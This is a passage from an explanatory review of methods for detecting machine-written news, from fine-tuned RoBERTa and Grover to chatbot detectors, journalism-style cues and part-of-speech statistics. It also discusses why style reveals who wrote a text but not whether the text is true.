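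The performance of even the newer methods depends heavily on which model wrote the text. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, reports that Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on news was 0.98 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 0.41 for DeepSeek-R1, which is worse than guessing. The main attraction of Fast-DetectGPT is that it needs no labelled examples, but without them a user would not notice this failure.

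### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

The other method needs labelled articles, but far fewer than a network learning English from scratch would need. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its successor RoBERTa learned English by predicting missing words. A program hides some words in a sentence, the network predicts them from the words on both sides, and training adjusts its 110 to 125 million internal numbers to make the right word more probable. To predict the missing word in "the council voted to ___ two libraries", a network has to learn that a verb belongs there, so it learns something about parts of speech without any tags.

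Fine-tuning then turns the network into a detector:

1. A program splits the article into words and pieces of words and cuts it off after 512 pieces. A 600-word story loses its ending.
2. The program puts a marker in front of the text. The network's 12 layers pass information between all the pieces, until the marker carries 768 numbers that depend on the whole passage.
3. A small added layer turns those 768 numbers into two scores, h for human and m for machine, and then into a probability.
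4. Training compares the probability with the correct label and changes every number in the network slightly, including the pretrained ones. Baidya and colleagues went through their training texts only once.

The formula in the third step, p = eᵐ/(eᵐ + eʰ), equals 1/(1 + e^(−z)) with z = m − h. So a fine-tuned detector ends in the logistic regression described earlier, but its inputs are 768 features that the network has learned and continues to adjust during training. Unlike a noun share, these features have no meaning that an editor can look up.

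Grover is the best-known early example of a news detector that learns from raw text. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained it on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites to write stories from details such as a site, a date and a headline. They then fine-tuned it as a detector on 5,000 human articles and 5,000 of its own. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly labelled 91.6% of test articles when the machine-written ones came from an equally large Grover.

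That figure depends a lot on the detector's size. A Grover detector about a quarter as large got 79.5% on the same generator. At that size GPT-2 reached 70.1% and BERT 68.0%, while FastText, which counts words and short sequences, reached 63.8%. Fröhling and Zubiaga later got 72.4% on Grover's text using counts, though on a different test set. So in those years a good set of counts did about as well as a network unrelated to the generator.

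Zellers and colleagues traced Grover's advantage as a detector to the way it chose words when generating text. At each step it drew only from the most probable words, which together made up, for example, 96% of the probability, and excluded the remaining tail. If each word of a human text has a 0.96 chance of falling inside that range, all the words of a 100-word text do so with probability 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7%. For 600 words the probability is about two in a hundred billion. A text with no words from the tail is therefore almost certainly Grover's, but only a detector with similar probabilities can identify where the tail begins. Text generated without the cut-off can be detected in a different way, because unlikely words accumulate and the text drifts further from human writing as it grows. Detection was hardest with cut-offs between 94% and 98%.

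All of this concerns wording, and Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that their detectors did not weigh evidence. It is less clear how well Grover detected text from other generators. Zellers and colleagues reported 96% accuracy on news from GPT-2, but *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) cites a later finding by Adaku Uchendu that Grover failed on text from any model but itself. By then most researchers had moved on to fine-tuning RoBERTa.

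### What detectors use in 2026

Researchers still fine-tune the older networks for particular jobs. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), for example, fine-tunes BERT to find Turkish news that ChatGPT has revised. The strongest detector of this type is Pangram, a commercial product. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024), who work for Pangram, describe a training method meant to reduce false accusations. They search a large collection of human writing for texts that the detector wrongly flags, have language models write close counterparts, and train the detector on both. The publishing platform Substack now uses Pangram, according to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026).

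Its main rival is now the general chatbot model, used without any training as a detector. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current chatbot models a text and asked who wrote it, with no examples and no web access. In a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly identified who wrote the wording 55% of the time. On the full collection of 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same as the trained detector Pangram 4.1. Among 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, which if anything makes the tie more convincing.

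Desai and colleagues also ran the models on 1,000 news articles published after all the models were released. The models' labels matched Pangram's on 93% to 98% of the articles, and the models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram labeled human-written. The correct labels in those cases are unknown, since a newer generator may have written some of the articles. The cheapest of the leading models, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. Counting words and parts of speech is far cheaper, but at under three cents an article the difference would rarely matter to a newspaper.

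### A benchmark of detector families

In the same March 2026 study, Baidya and colleagues ran the same tests on detectors that use counts, networks or a mixture of the two. They used two collections of answers to questions, neither of them news. HC3 pairs human answers with ChatGPT's on 23,363 questions. ELI5 has 15,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, with answers by people and by the model Mistral 7B. They matched human and machine answers to within 20% in length, then trained each detector on one collection and tested it on both.

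The table gives the AUROC of the three detectors that matter most here. A random forest, which averages the votes of 100 decision trees, received 22 classical features such as sentence length, type-token ratio and comma density. The "stylometric hybrid" applied boosted trees to more than 60 features, including the shares of part-of-speech tags, readability formulas, stock phrases and the perplexity of each sentence under GPT-2. RoBERTa received only the text.

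| Detector | HC3, trained on HC3 | ELI5, trained on ELI5 | HC3, trained on ELI5 | ELI5, trained on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 22 features | 0.977 | 0.962 | 0.634 | 0.783 |
| Stylometric hybrid | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.904 | 0.863 |
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.974 |

In-domain, the hybrid is as good as RoBERTa. Out-of-domain it falls behind, though far less than the random forest does.

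The hybrid scored 0.904, but much of its advantage over the random forest may come from word predictability, which is the raw-text method, and not from the extra counts. One of the features it relied on most, alongside the density of connecting words and of phrases like "it is worth noting", was the variation in perplexity from sentence to sentence, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. In an invented example, a person's four sentences might have perplexities of 20, 60, 25 and 95, giving 0.60, and a model's might have 22, 25, 21 and 24, giving 0.07. Baidya and colleagues credit this feature for the hybrid's performance on unfamiliar text. They report no ablation that removes the perplexity features, but GPT-2's perplexity on its own, with no training, scored 0.910 on HC3 and 0.907 on ELI5, slightly above the hybrid's score on whichever collection it had not trained on.

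Access to the words isn't enough by itself, either. A small network that looked for short runs of words, with no pretraining, scored 0.9995 on HC3, where it was trained, but only 0.83 on ELI5, below the hybrid. RoBERTa's lead seems to come from what it learned about English during pretraining.

AUROC also doesn't measure how many errors a detector makes at a given cut-off, which matters to an editor. After training on HC3, RoBERTa gave nearly every machine answer in ELI5 a score close to 1, but only 80% of its labels were right at the usual cut-off of 0.5. Almost all of the errors must have been on human answers, so it wrongly flagged roughly 40% of the human answers. The hybrid missed about half of the machine answers and flagged perhaps 7% of the human ones. A higher cut-off would fix most of RoBERTa's problem, but choosing one requires labelled examples of the new kind of text.

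The same thing happened on news. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, tested RoBERTa on 150-word articles from HuffPost headlines, some written by the site's journalists and some by three open models. After training on a version of HC3, RoBERTa caught nearly every machine article but also flagged 43% of the human ones. After training on a more varied collection, it flagged only one of 1,199 human articles but missed 52% of the machine ones. Its AUROC was still 0.995, which means it ranked the articles almost perfectly but its classification threshold was in the wrong place.

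The benchmark's transfer test mostly changes the generator and only slightly changes the kind of writing, because more than two-thirds of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. Moving from Reddit to a newspaper would change the writing more. The study also concluded, from tests of models up to GPT-4o mini, that prompting a chatbot model lags far behind fine-tuning, but Desai and colleagues' results had overtaken that conclusion by December.

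### Journalism cues added to a network

Supporters of counting can answer that the two approaches combine well. Kumarage and colleagues, a team that included journalists, reasoned that professional news follows house rules which a language model may imitate imperfectly. Many American newsrooms use the stylebook of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency. It calls for "Nov. 7", "6 p.m." and "two" where others might write "November 7", "6 PM" and "2", and it usually omits the Oxford comma, the one before "and" in a list. The sentence *On November 7 at 6 PM, the council will close 2 libraries, a pool, and a park* breaks all four rules. Their detector, J-Guard, measures how far an article departs from such conventions. They count 14 cues and describe 13:

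- Structure and grammar: words per sentence, sentences per paragraph, words in the first sentence, words in the first paragraph, and the number of sentences per paragraph in the passive voice and in the past tense
- Punctuation per paragraph: exclamation marks, number signs, apostrophes and Oxford commas
- Breaches of AP format: dates, times and numbers

Kumarage and colleagues base part of their list on the odd assumption that the past tense is uncommon in news, when most reports of events are written almost entirely in it. The assumption does no harm, because training determines whether a cue points towards a human or a machine.

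If the 14 cue values were simply added to RoBERTa's 768 numbers, they might have little influence. J-Guard therefore rescales the cues, joins them to the 768 and rescales the combined list of 782. An extra block of layers, the guidance head, expands this list to 1,024 numbers, which gives the network more capacity to learn how cues and wording interact, and then compresses it to 256. A final block turns the 256 into the two scores. All the parts are trained together, so RoBERTa can adapt to the cues.

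The human-written articles in the tests came from CNN and the Washington Post. For the ChatGPT test, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the headlines of 9,000 such articles and had it write its own versions. The network without cues was a RoBERTa detector that OpenAI had built for GPT-2 and the researchers had fine-tuned again on news.

| Detector (AUROC) | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | Average of six generators |
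|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the cues alone | 0.931 | 0.912 | 0.883 | 0.888 |
| Fine-tuned network alone | 0.980 | 0.951 | 0.925 | 0.961 |
| J-Guard | 0.975 | 0.968 | 0.934 | 0.967 |

Fourteen simple cues worked surprisingly well by themselves. Adding them to a network raised the average AUROC by 0.006, which cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 3.9% to 3.3%. The gain was small but held for all four pretrained networks that the researchers tried as a base. The cues helped more on text altered to evade detection, where AUROC fell by about 0.07 on average for J-Guard, which includes the cues, and by nearly 0.15 for the network alone.

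These results support a modest case for counting, in which a network does most of the detection and counts make it more reliable. J-Guard needs training articles from every generator it is meant to detect, and Kumarage and colleagues expect it to do worse on human news from outlets that don't follow professional conventions. A user could also ask a chatbot to follow AP style, and the researchers left testing this case to future work.

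### Reasons an accused writer could check

The remaining argument for word and part-of-speech counts is that a reporter accused of using a chatbot can check the counts behind the verdict. But checking them confirms only that the counts are accurate, not whether they reflect a chatbot's writing or the story's topic, so the verdict is still hard to rebut.

Explanations of a network's verdict can be worse. Shapley values work on networks too, with each word as a feature, and Morloher and colleagues computed them for RoBERTa. Among the words that pushed machine-written news towards the correct label were "If", "interested" and "questions", because the models often ended a story with an offer of help to anyone interested. An editor could make sense of that, although the prompt, which asked for copy for a neighbourhood app, may have encouraged such endings. In a Wikipedia article that the detector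 wrongly attributed to a machine, the words that pushed it towards that label included "John", "original" and "an", which give a writer nothing to respond to. A machine-written court report passed as human largely because of names that the language model had made up.

Prompted chatbot models explain their verdicts in ordinary sentences, with quotations from the article. Desai and colleagues found that different models mostly cited the same evidence, such as heavily hedged claims, but agreed less on which piece decided the verdict. The stated reason may also have had little influence on the verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations for entirely human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as a sign that it predated chatbots. But when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated texts, no more than four verdicts changed on either question, about as many as when they ran the same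 prompt twice.

Pangram explains less about its results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes how it splits an article into segments, scores each one and gives an overall label, so a reporter can see which segments look suspicious but not why. However, it flagged none of the 9,687 human-written texts in Desai and colleagues' test, while StylOch, whose features anyone can look up, wrongly flagged about one in eight human texts in the 2025 PAN contest. The two tests used different texts, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of this size. The more accurate detector is the better choice for a newspaper, since a reason that can be checked does little for someone who should never have been accused. Still, the rare reporter whose work Pangram does flag has only a score to contest. Kumarage and colleagues advise against using their own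 partly readable detector to flag or remove articles unless a person makes the final decision.

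## The view that style is the wrong test for false news

One reason Iaquinta and von Atzingen gave for detecting ChatGPT's articles was that ChatGPT makes false news easy to produce. A detector helps against false news only if machine-written articles are false more often than others. Honest writers also use language models, for example to complete or tidy a sentence, and their articles may be accurate.

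Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, argued that style can show who or what wrote a text but not whether the text is true. Researchers had used stylometry both to identify authors, as with the Federalist papers, and to detect lies, because people's style tends to shift when they deceive. A language model writes in much the same style whether a claim is true or false, and whatever its user intends. Schuster and colleagues added that false text from a model may be harder to detect than a person's, because honest writers who use the same model produce text in the same style.

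### Tests on CNN and New York Times stories

Zellers and colleagues had studied fake articles that Grover generated in full. Schuster and colleagues instead put a few false statements into otherwise true stories, because people who lie tend to stay close to the truth.

In their first experiment, a language model adds a sentence to a news story. A responsible user keeps the addition only if it is true, and a malicious user keeps it only if it is false. The researchers took CNN stories from an existing collection that pairs them with questions, removed the sentence containing the answer from each story, put the question at the end, and had Grover write an answer. They discarded the 29% of Grover's answers that made no sense and labelled the rest by hand, counting an answer as false if any part of it was. In a story about Argentina's grain taxes, for example, Grover wrote that an opponent of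 the president had appealed for dialogue, when the president herself had done so.

The detector, fine-tuned on labelled examples, told false answers from true ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of its success came from length, because longer answers have more chances to contain an error. A classifier that used only length reached 56%. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%. A volunteer given the same task did about as well as the detector, with an F1 of 0.68 against 0.71. A second volunteer, who could look things up, scored 0.84. The volunteers' scores are rough because they come from only two people judging about 100 examples.

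The second experiment altered New York Times articles without writing new sentences. A program deleted "not" or "no" in some places and inserted the same number elsewhere, using GPT-2 to find spots where the word would fit. One altered story reported that Betsy DeVos, then the nominee for education secretary, did know the difference between two measures of school performance, when the original said that she did not. With two changes per article, the detector was 53% accurate, close to guessing. With six or ten it was 65% accurate, and even at ten it caught only 47% of the altered articles. People who saw the negations highlighted caught 59% of the articles with two changes. In the ones they missed, the added negation had changed the meaning only 60% of the time, so some of the "false" articles were not false.

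The same kind of detector did much better when it had to find machine-written text:

| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True and false answers, all by Grover | 71% |
| Original and altered New York Times articles, 2 changes | 53% |
| Original and altered New York Times articles, 6 or 10 changes | 65% |
| Answers by Grover and answers by people | 83% |
| New York Times articles with and without one sentence by GPT-2 | 95% |
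| Whole texts by people and by GPT-2 | 94% |

The 71% and 83% are the fairest comparison because they come from the same set-up, and the gap between them is smaller than the one between 53% and 95%. The high scores also depend on training examples from the same source. Without them, the detector got only 37% right on articles with one added sentence.

### What this implies for counts

Schuster and colleagues used the largest version of Grover as their detector and did not count words or parts of speech. They still call the method stylometry, including in their paper's title, because the neural network learns features of style on its own.

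A detector based on counts would probably have done worse than Grover. Part of Grover's 71% may come from content, because it could detect that an answer clashed with the rest of the story or with what it had learned from years of news. Counts keep almost none of that information. The design of the second experiment makes them fail. If a program deletes "not" from one sentence and inserts it in another, the article has the same tokens, so its stopword ratio, average sentence length and, barring tagging errors, tag distribution stay the same. All 13 of Iaquinta and von Atzingen's numbers would then be identical for the true article and the false one. Only features that keep the order of words or tags would change.

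The same design weakens the experiment as evidence about language models. A person who moved the "not" by hand would produce the same text, which would be just as hard to detect. Neither experiment included falsehoods that people had composed, so neither shows that people's falsehoods are easier to detect than models'. The evidence for that comes from research on lying and is not overwhelming. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, cite a meta-analysis of 3,653 classifiers that separated human lies from truths with 74.4% accuracy on average. That is only slightly above Grover's 71% on machine-written answers, though the material was very different and included fake reviews and court transcripts. Their own experiment supports Schuster and colleagues more directly. When a language model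 reworded people's statements, it made generic changes that signalled truth, even when told to make a true statement sound like a lie.

### False news by human writers

Lies in a review or in court may also differ from false news, where the writer is often repeating someone else's claim. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) tested style on real articles from the weeks before the 2016 American election. Journalists at BuzzFeed had checked the claims in 1,627 articles from nine publishers. Three of the publishers were mainstream (ABC News, CNN and Politico) and six were "hyperpartisan", meaning extremely one-sided, three on the left and three on the right.

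This study counted runs of up to three stopwords or part-of-speech tags, and its other features included ten readability scores, the share of quoted words and the average paragraph length. It trained a random forest on articles from some of the publishers and tested it on articles from the others, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising a particular site's habits.

The classifier separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with 75% accuracy and an F1 of 0.78 for the hyperpartisan class. It caught 89% of the hyperpartisan articles but wrongly flagged 38% of the mainstream ones. Left-wing and right-wing articles were similar in style. A classifier trained without left-wing articles still recognised 74% of them as hyperpartisan.

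Potthast and colleagues then tried to separate false from true articles within the hyperpartisan set. Accuracy was 55%, and the best F1 for the false class was 0.46. The classifier did worse than calling every article true, which would have given 61% accuracy, or calling every article false, which would have given an F1 of 0.56. The labels may have made the task harder, because 212 of the 299 articles counted as false mixed true and false claims, and much of their text may have been ordinary reporting. Still, humans wrote these articles, and their style should have shifted if the premise of Schuster and colleagues carried over to news.

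### Flagging unreliable publishers

Style may still help by identifying the kind of publisher. In the BuzzFeed collection, 97% of the false articles came from hyperpartisan sites, and Potthast and colleagues suggested using style to choose which articles a slower fact-checking system should examine. Of the 1,563 articles that made factual claims, 19% were false. If the classifier catches false hyperpartisan articles at the same rate as other hyperpartisan articles, a rough estimate from their figures is that it would flag about 980 articles, about 27% of them false. Fact-checkers would read 62% of the articles and find 88% of the false ones. That would save some work, but the classifier would also flag more than a third of mainstream articles.

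A better target may be "pink slime", low-quality, mass-produced articles on sites that pose as local newspapers and hide who funds them. *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025), by the team behind *Seeing Through AI's Lens* and two others, sampled 40,000 of these articles from a collection published between 2021 and 2023. Removing near-duplicates cut the sample by 76%, compared with 10% for legitimate local news, because the sites reuse templates and change only the place names and figures. That left 9,473 pink slime articles to compare with 10,000 legitimate local ones.

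| Feature | Pink slime | Local news |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences per article | 8.8 | 23.0 |
| Share of simple sentences | 60.1% | 44.3% |
| Adjectives per 1,000 words | 75 | 65 |
| Root type-token ratio | 7.26 | 10.16 |

The root type-token ratio measures lexical diversity by dividing the number of distinct words by the square root of the total number of words, which only partly corrects for length. The first library sentence has 19 distinct words out of 20, which gives a ratio of 4.25, and adding the second sentence raises it to 4.46. Part of the gap in vocabulary may therefore come from pink slime articles being shorter.

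The order of part-of-speech tags also differed. Many of the most typical three-tag sequences in local news began with an auxiliary, followed for example by a pronoun and a conjunction, which suggests sentences with several clauses. Pink slime relied more on nouns and determiners followed by prepositions. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found that auxiliaries were more common in language models' output than in human news, so auxiliaries may no longer indicate legitimate reporting once a site switches from templates to a chatbot.

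Using word and part-of-speech statistics, the best classifier, a random forest, reached 78.6% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for fine-tuned BERT. Shahriar and colleagues kept whole groups of similar articles out of training, so neither could score well by memorising a template. However, the count-based classifiers relied most on the numbers of sentences and distinct noun phrases, which both grow with length, so they could wrongly flag a legitimate newspaper that runs short items.

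Rewriting the pink slime articles with a language model made them much harder for BERT to detect. To counter this, Shahriar and colleagues continued BERT's training, with each adjustment a hundredth of its original size, on a mixture of local news, rewritten pink slime and some of the original pink slime. The F1 on rewritten articles rose from 49% to 74%, while the F1 on unaltered articles fell by one point. Leaving the original pink slime out of the mixture raised the F1 on rewritten articles to 75% but lowered it by three points on unaltered articles. The method requires examples of the rewriting, and even then it recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

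None of these scores measures whether a story is true. Pink slime sites publish genuine agency stories and automated reports from real data alongside partisan pieces, and a templated story about petrol prices can be correct. Shahriar and colleagues did not check the articles' facts, but they ran three detectors trained on false news. Only 7% of the pink slime articles were labelled "fake" by all three detectors, and 60% were labelled "fake" by none.

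### Newer tests of the 2019 claim

The claim that style reveals whether a machine wrote a text has held up well, and the detectors that Desai and colleagues tested in 2026 are far more reliable than Grover was. The claim that style does not reveal whether a text is true has had less direct testing, mostly on older models, and some results appear to contradict it.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*, used collections in which a model wrote both the true and the false articles. They instructed a second model to rewrite each article as fake news, and recorded the probability it assigned to each word of the original text. Words from false articles tended to have higher probabilities. A classifier using these probabilities was 94% accurate on celebrity news by GPT-3.5, and between 92% and 95% accurate on news by three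 other models, all released by 2023. BERT, given only the text, was 87.5% accurate on the GPT-3.5 articles.

These scores are far above the 71% reported in 2019, but the task was easier in one respect. Schuster and colleagues drew their true and false answers from the same kind of story and the same prompt. Wang and colleagues based theirs on separate sets of true and false human articles and matched them by length, not by event, so a classifier may have partly learned which subjects, such as gossip, and which claims go with false stories.

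Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, kept the model and topic fixed and changed only the request. When they asked two open models from 2024 for misinformation, vague phrases such as "many residents" and "in recent months" appeared about once or more per paragraph. These phrases did not appear when the request was neutral. The misinformation also used shorter words in nine of ten comparisons. So a model's style can change with its user's motive if the prompt states that motive, but this does not mean that the style marks falsehood. Two people checked 150 texts from the study's main collection, which other models wrote in response to similar requests, and found none verifiably false. Conversely, the user whom Schuster and colleagues imagined never asks for a lie but keeps the model's mistakes.

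In real-world news, knowing whether a machine wrote an article is little help in judging whether it is true. Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Speculation*, ran machine-text detectors on American election news from 2023 and flagged 2.61% of the real articles and 3.27% of the fake ones. If real and fake articles were equally common, only 56% of the flagged articles would be fake. Among social media posts that fact-checkers had rated, the detectors flagged 1.36% of the false ones and 0.76% of the true ones, but the second figure represents only about six posts. The detectors' false positive rate on test collections ranged from 0.3% to 5.8%, so many of the flags may be errors. Chatbots have also become far more common since 2023.

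Treating style or origin as a sign of falsehood can harm honest publishers. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, cites a 2023 study by Su and colleagues in which fake-news detectors labelled true stories as fake after a language model had paraphrased them. Lai also asked four chatbot models to judge true articles. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled celebrity stories fake about nine and ten percentage points more often than hard news, respectively, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Rewriting the celebrity stories in the style of hard news made little consistent difference, so the gap seems to have come largely from the subject.

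## Which features differ between machine and human news

A count-based detector relies on differences between the word and part-of-speech counts of human and machine news. Most of these differences are a percentage point or two, and several reverse when the generator is a chatbot rather than a base model.

### Tag shares in 13,371 New York Times items

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues made the most detailed comparison for news. They collected 13,371 items that the New York Times published between October 2023 and January 2024, after all six models they tested had been released, so the texts could not have been in any model's training data. The models were four sizes of LLaMA, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, plus Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. Each model generated text from a headline and three opening words.

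The human texts are lead paragraphs, which open and summarize news stories, and they average roughly two sentences and 44 tokens. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) gives average sentence lengths for the same collection. The table shows these with the tag shares and the two measures of lexical diversity described earlier.

| Feature | Journalists | Six base models |
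|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 19.69% | 17.44–17.85% |
| Adjectives | 7.58% | 6.69–6.86% |
| Prepositions | 11.36% | 10.30–10.75% |
| Verbs | 9.97% | 9.23–10.37% |
| Determiners | 9.04% | 8.63–10.72% |
| Pronouns | 5.32% | 6.11–7.33% |
| Auxiliaries | 3.81% | 5.41–6.02% |
| Tokens per sentence | 22.3 | 18.2–19.4 |
| Standardised type-token ratio | 0.491 | 0.424–0.466 |
| MTLD | 96.5 | 57.4–94.6 |

The largest relative difference is in auxiliaries, which the models used 42% to 58% more often than the journalists did. Verbs and determiners are poor evidence of whether a machine wrote an article, because the journalists' share falls inside the models' range. The top of that range for determiners comes from Falcon alone, which used far more of them than any other model.

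Sentence length varies more in the journalists' writing than in the largest LLaMA's, which the averages do not show. Based on the study's counts, 12% of the journalists' sentences have more than 40 tokens, compared with 5% of the model's. About half of the journalists' sentences have between 11 and 30 tokens, versus 63% of the model's.

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that generating text by probability would make sentence lengths more uniform, because it produces fewer extremes. They also suggest that the models blur the differences between genres, so their news is less typical of news. They read the extra numbers, symbols and auxiliaries as a sign of language that aims to sound objective. The numbers and symbols are weak support for this. Numerals make up 1.8% of the journalists' tokens and about 2% of the models', and the gap in symbols is about one per thousand tokens, which a house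 style that spells out "percent" could produce.

A simpler explanation for the differences in auxiliaries, nouns and adjectives is that reporters compress a lead by packing description around nouns, while models spread the same facts over more clauses. A reporter might write *The mayor, a former librarian, will close two old libraries*, where a model might write *The mayor was a librarian. She is going to close two libraries, which are old.* The second version has more auxiliaries and pronouns, and its sentences are shorter on average. The study's counts of grammatical links are consistent with this explanation. The linking verb "be", as in "the libraries are old", accounts for 1.26% of the journalists' words and between 1.86% and 2.28% of the models'. Adjectives attached directly to a noun account for 6.98% of the journalists' words and at most 5.79% of the models'.

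Larger models wrote slightly more like the journalists. The gap between LLaMA and the journalists in how often they used auxiliary verbs was about an eighth smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

The table may not apply well to a newspaper's daily news stories. It covers only leads, and journalists' full articles probably have a higher share of auxiliaries and pronouns because the body of a story contains quotations such as "we will be watching this". Also, about 26% of the items were reviews, editorials, obituaries and similar pieces rather than news reports.

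The models also had no facts beyond the headline. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues considered a fairer test in which people would write leads from headlines alone, but it would have cost too much. They also left out instruction-tuned models, which someone producing machine-written news today would use.

### What a gap of two percentage points is worth

The shares of nouns and auxiliaries each differ by about two percentage points between human and machine news, but the difference in auxiliaries is much more useful to a detector. Auxiliaries are rarer than nouns, so their share varies less by chance, which makes a difference of the same size easier to detect.

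Suppose, for simplicity, that each token is an auxiliary or not independently of the others. If the share is p for journalists and q for models, the gap in an article of n tokens, measured in standard deviations, is

d = |q − p| × √n / √((p(1−p) + q(1−q)) / 2)

The six models average 5.68% auxiliaries, so a 500-token article would have about 28 if a model wrote it and 19 if a journalist did. The count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.7, so the gap is just under two standard deviations. In a 60-token lead, the expected counts are 3.4 and 2.3, and the gap is about 0.7 standard deviations.

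| Feature | Expected count in 500 tokens, journalist | Expected count in 500 tokens, model | Gap at 500 tokens | Gap at 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliaries | 19 | 28 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Pronouns | 27 | 35 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Nouns | 98 | 88 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Adjectives | 38 | 34 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If auxiliary counts follow a bell curve, the gap of two standard deviations in full articles gives an AUROC of about 0.92, and the gap of 0.7 in leads gives about 0.69. Auxiliaries alone would therefore separate machine from human news fairly well in full articles but poorly in leads.

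Real text varies more than this calculation assumes, as Mosteller and Wallace found with Hamilton's "may", so the true separation is smaller. For example, one auxiliary makes another nearby more likely, as in "would be sold". If such effects doubled the variance, the gap at 500 tokens would fall to 1.4 standard deviations and the AUROC to about 0.84.

Combining features separates machine from human news better than using one alone. The four in the table would together separate 500-token articles by 2.8 standard deviations if they were independent, but they overlap, because writers usually use a pronoun in place of a noun, and a larger share of one tag leaves a smaller share for the rest. Adding a fifth or sixth tag therefore helps less than its own gap suggests, which may be one reason why Iaquinta and von Atzingen's larger networks did no better with the same 13 numbers.

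### The same paragraphs under a formal grammar

Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) analysed the same human and machine paragraphs with a different tool in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*. Their results are a check on the method but not independent evidence about journalists and models, since any quirk in the data would affect both studies. Carlos Gómez-Rodríguez also worked on both studies, and on Gude and colleagues' later one.

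The tool was the English Resource Grammar, a set of rules that linguists wrote by hand. It has 298 syntactic constructions, such as a noun with a relative clause, and 1,398 lexical types, which are much more specific than part-of-speech tags. For example, the noun "law" has different types in "the law" and "a law that drivers must wear seat belts" because a clause completes it in the second.

In samples of 25,000 sentences, journalists wrote 939 fragments beginning with a conjunction, such as "But the observation suits him", and the models averaged 2,076. The models also used more relative clauses (6,721 against 4,929) and questions (428 against 268). Journalists used more participial clauses, such as "having tried that" (1,736 against 1,116). The journalists' sentences were longer, so the models' excess of fragments, relative clauses and questions is greater per word than per sentence.

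Zamaraeva and colleagues then compared whole collections by counting how often each construction occurred in each one and computing the cosine similarity of the counts, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. The LLaMA and Mistral models scored at least 0.9996 with one another. The New York Times paragraphs were slightly closer to the models' imitations of the Times (0.9950 to 0.9965) than to Wall Street Journal articles (0.9949), and less similar to Wikipedia (0.9833).

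They repeated the comparison for 12 Times writers with more than 100 sentences each. The writers differed from one another more than a writer typically differed from a model, and the models hardly differed from each other, so a language model resembles an average journalist. The mixture model used by Sicard-Noel and colleagues is well suited to a tight group of machine texts inside a wide spread of human ones. But the human writers nearest the middle of the spread would be the ones mistaken for machines.

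No single construction differed significantly between human and machine text after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction is necessary because a test with a 5% error rate, run on hundreds of constructions, will find some differences by chance. In this case, though, the result is only weak evidence about whether the constructions differ.

The test treated each collection as one observation, with three human collections (the Times, the Wall Street Journal and Wikipedia) and six by models. There are 84 ways to choose three of the nine collections, so even a construction that separates the two groups perfectly gets a p-value of 2/84, or 0.0238. Under the usual form of the correction for multiple comparisons, nearly half of the constructions tested would have had to separate the groups perfectly for any to be significant. With so few collections, the lack of significant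 results does not show that human and model grammar are the same.

### Chatbots reverse several of the differences

Gude and colleagues repeated the experiment with new Times leads from February to May 2025 and six instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, LLaMA 3.3, a later Mistral 7B and GPT-4o. They instructed each model to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of two or three sentences from the headline and three opening words.

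The journalists' average sentence length barely changed, from 22.3 tokens in the earlier collection to 22.2. The models went from writing shorter sentences than the journalists to writing longer ones.

| Collection | Tokens per sentence | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists, 2023–24 | 22.3 | 33% |
| Six base models | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% |
| Journalists, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% |
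| Six instruction-tuned models | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% |

A detector trained on the base models to treat short sentences as a sign of machine writing would be wrong about every one of the newer models. It is less clear that instruction tuning caused the change, because the newer models are also generally larger, were trained on more text and were given a different prompt. A limit of two or three sentences may itself encourage long ones. The two Mistral models are the closest pair, since both have 7 billion parameters, and their average sentence length rose from 18.4 tokens to 25.9.

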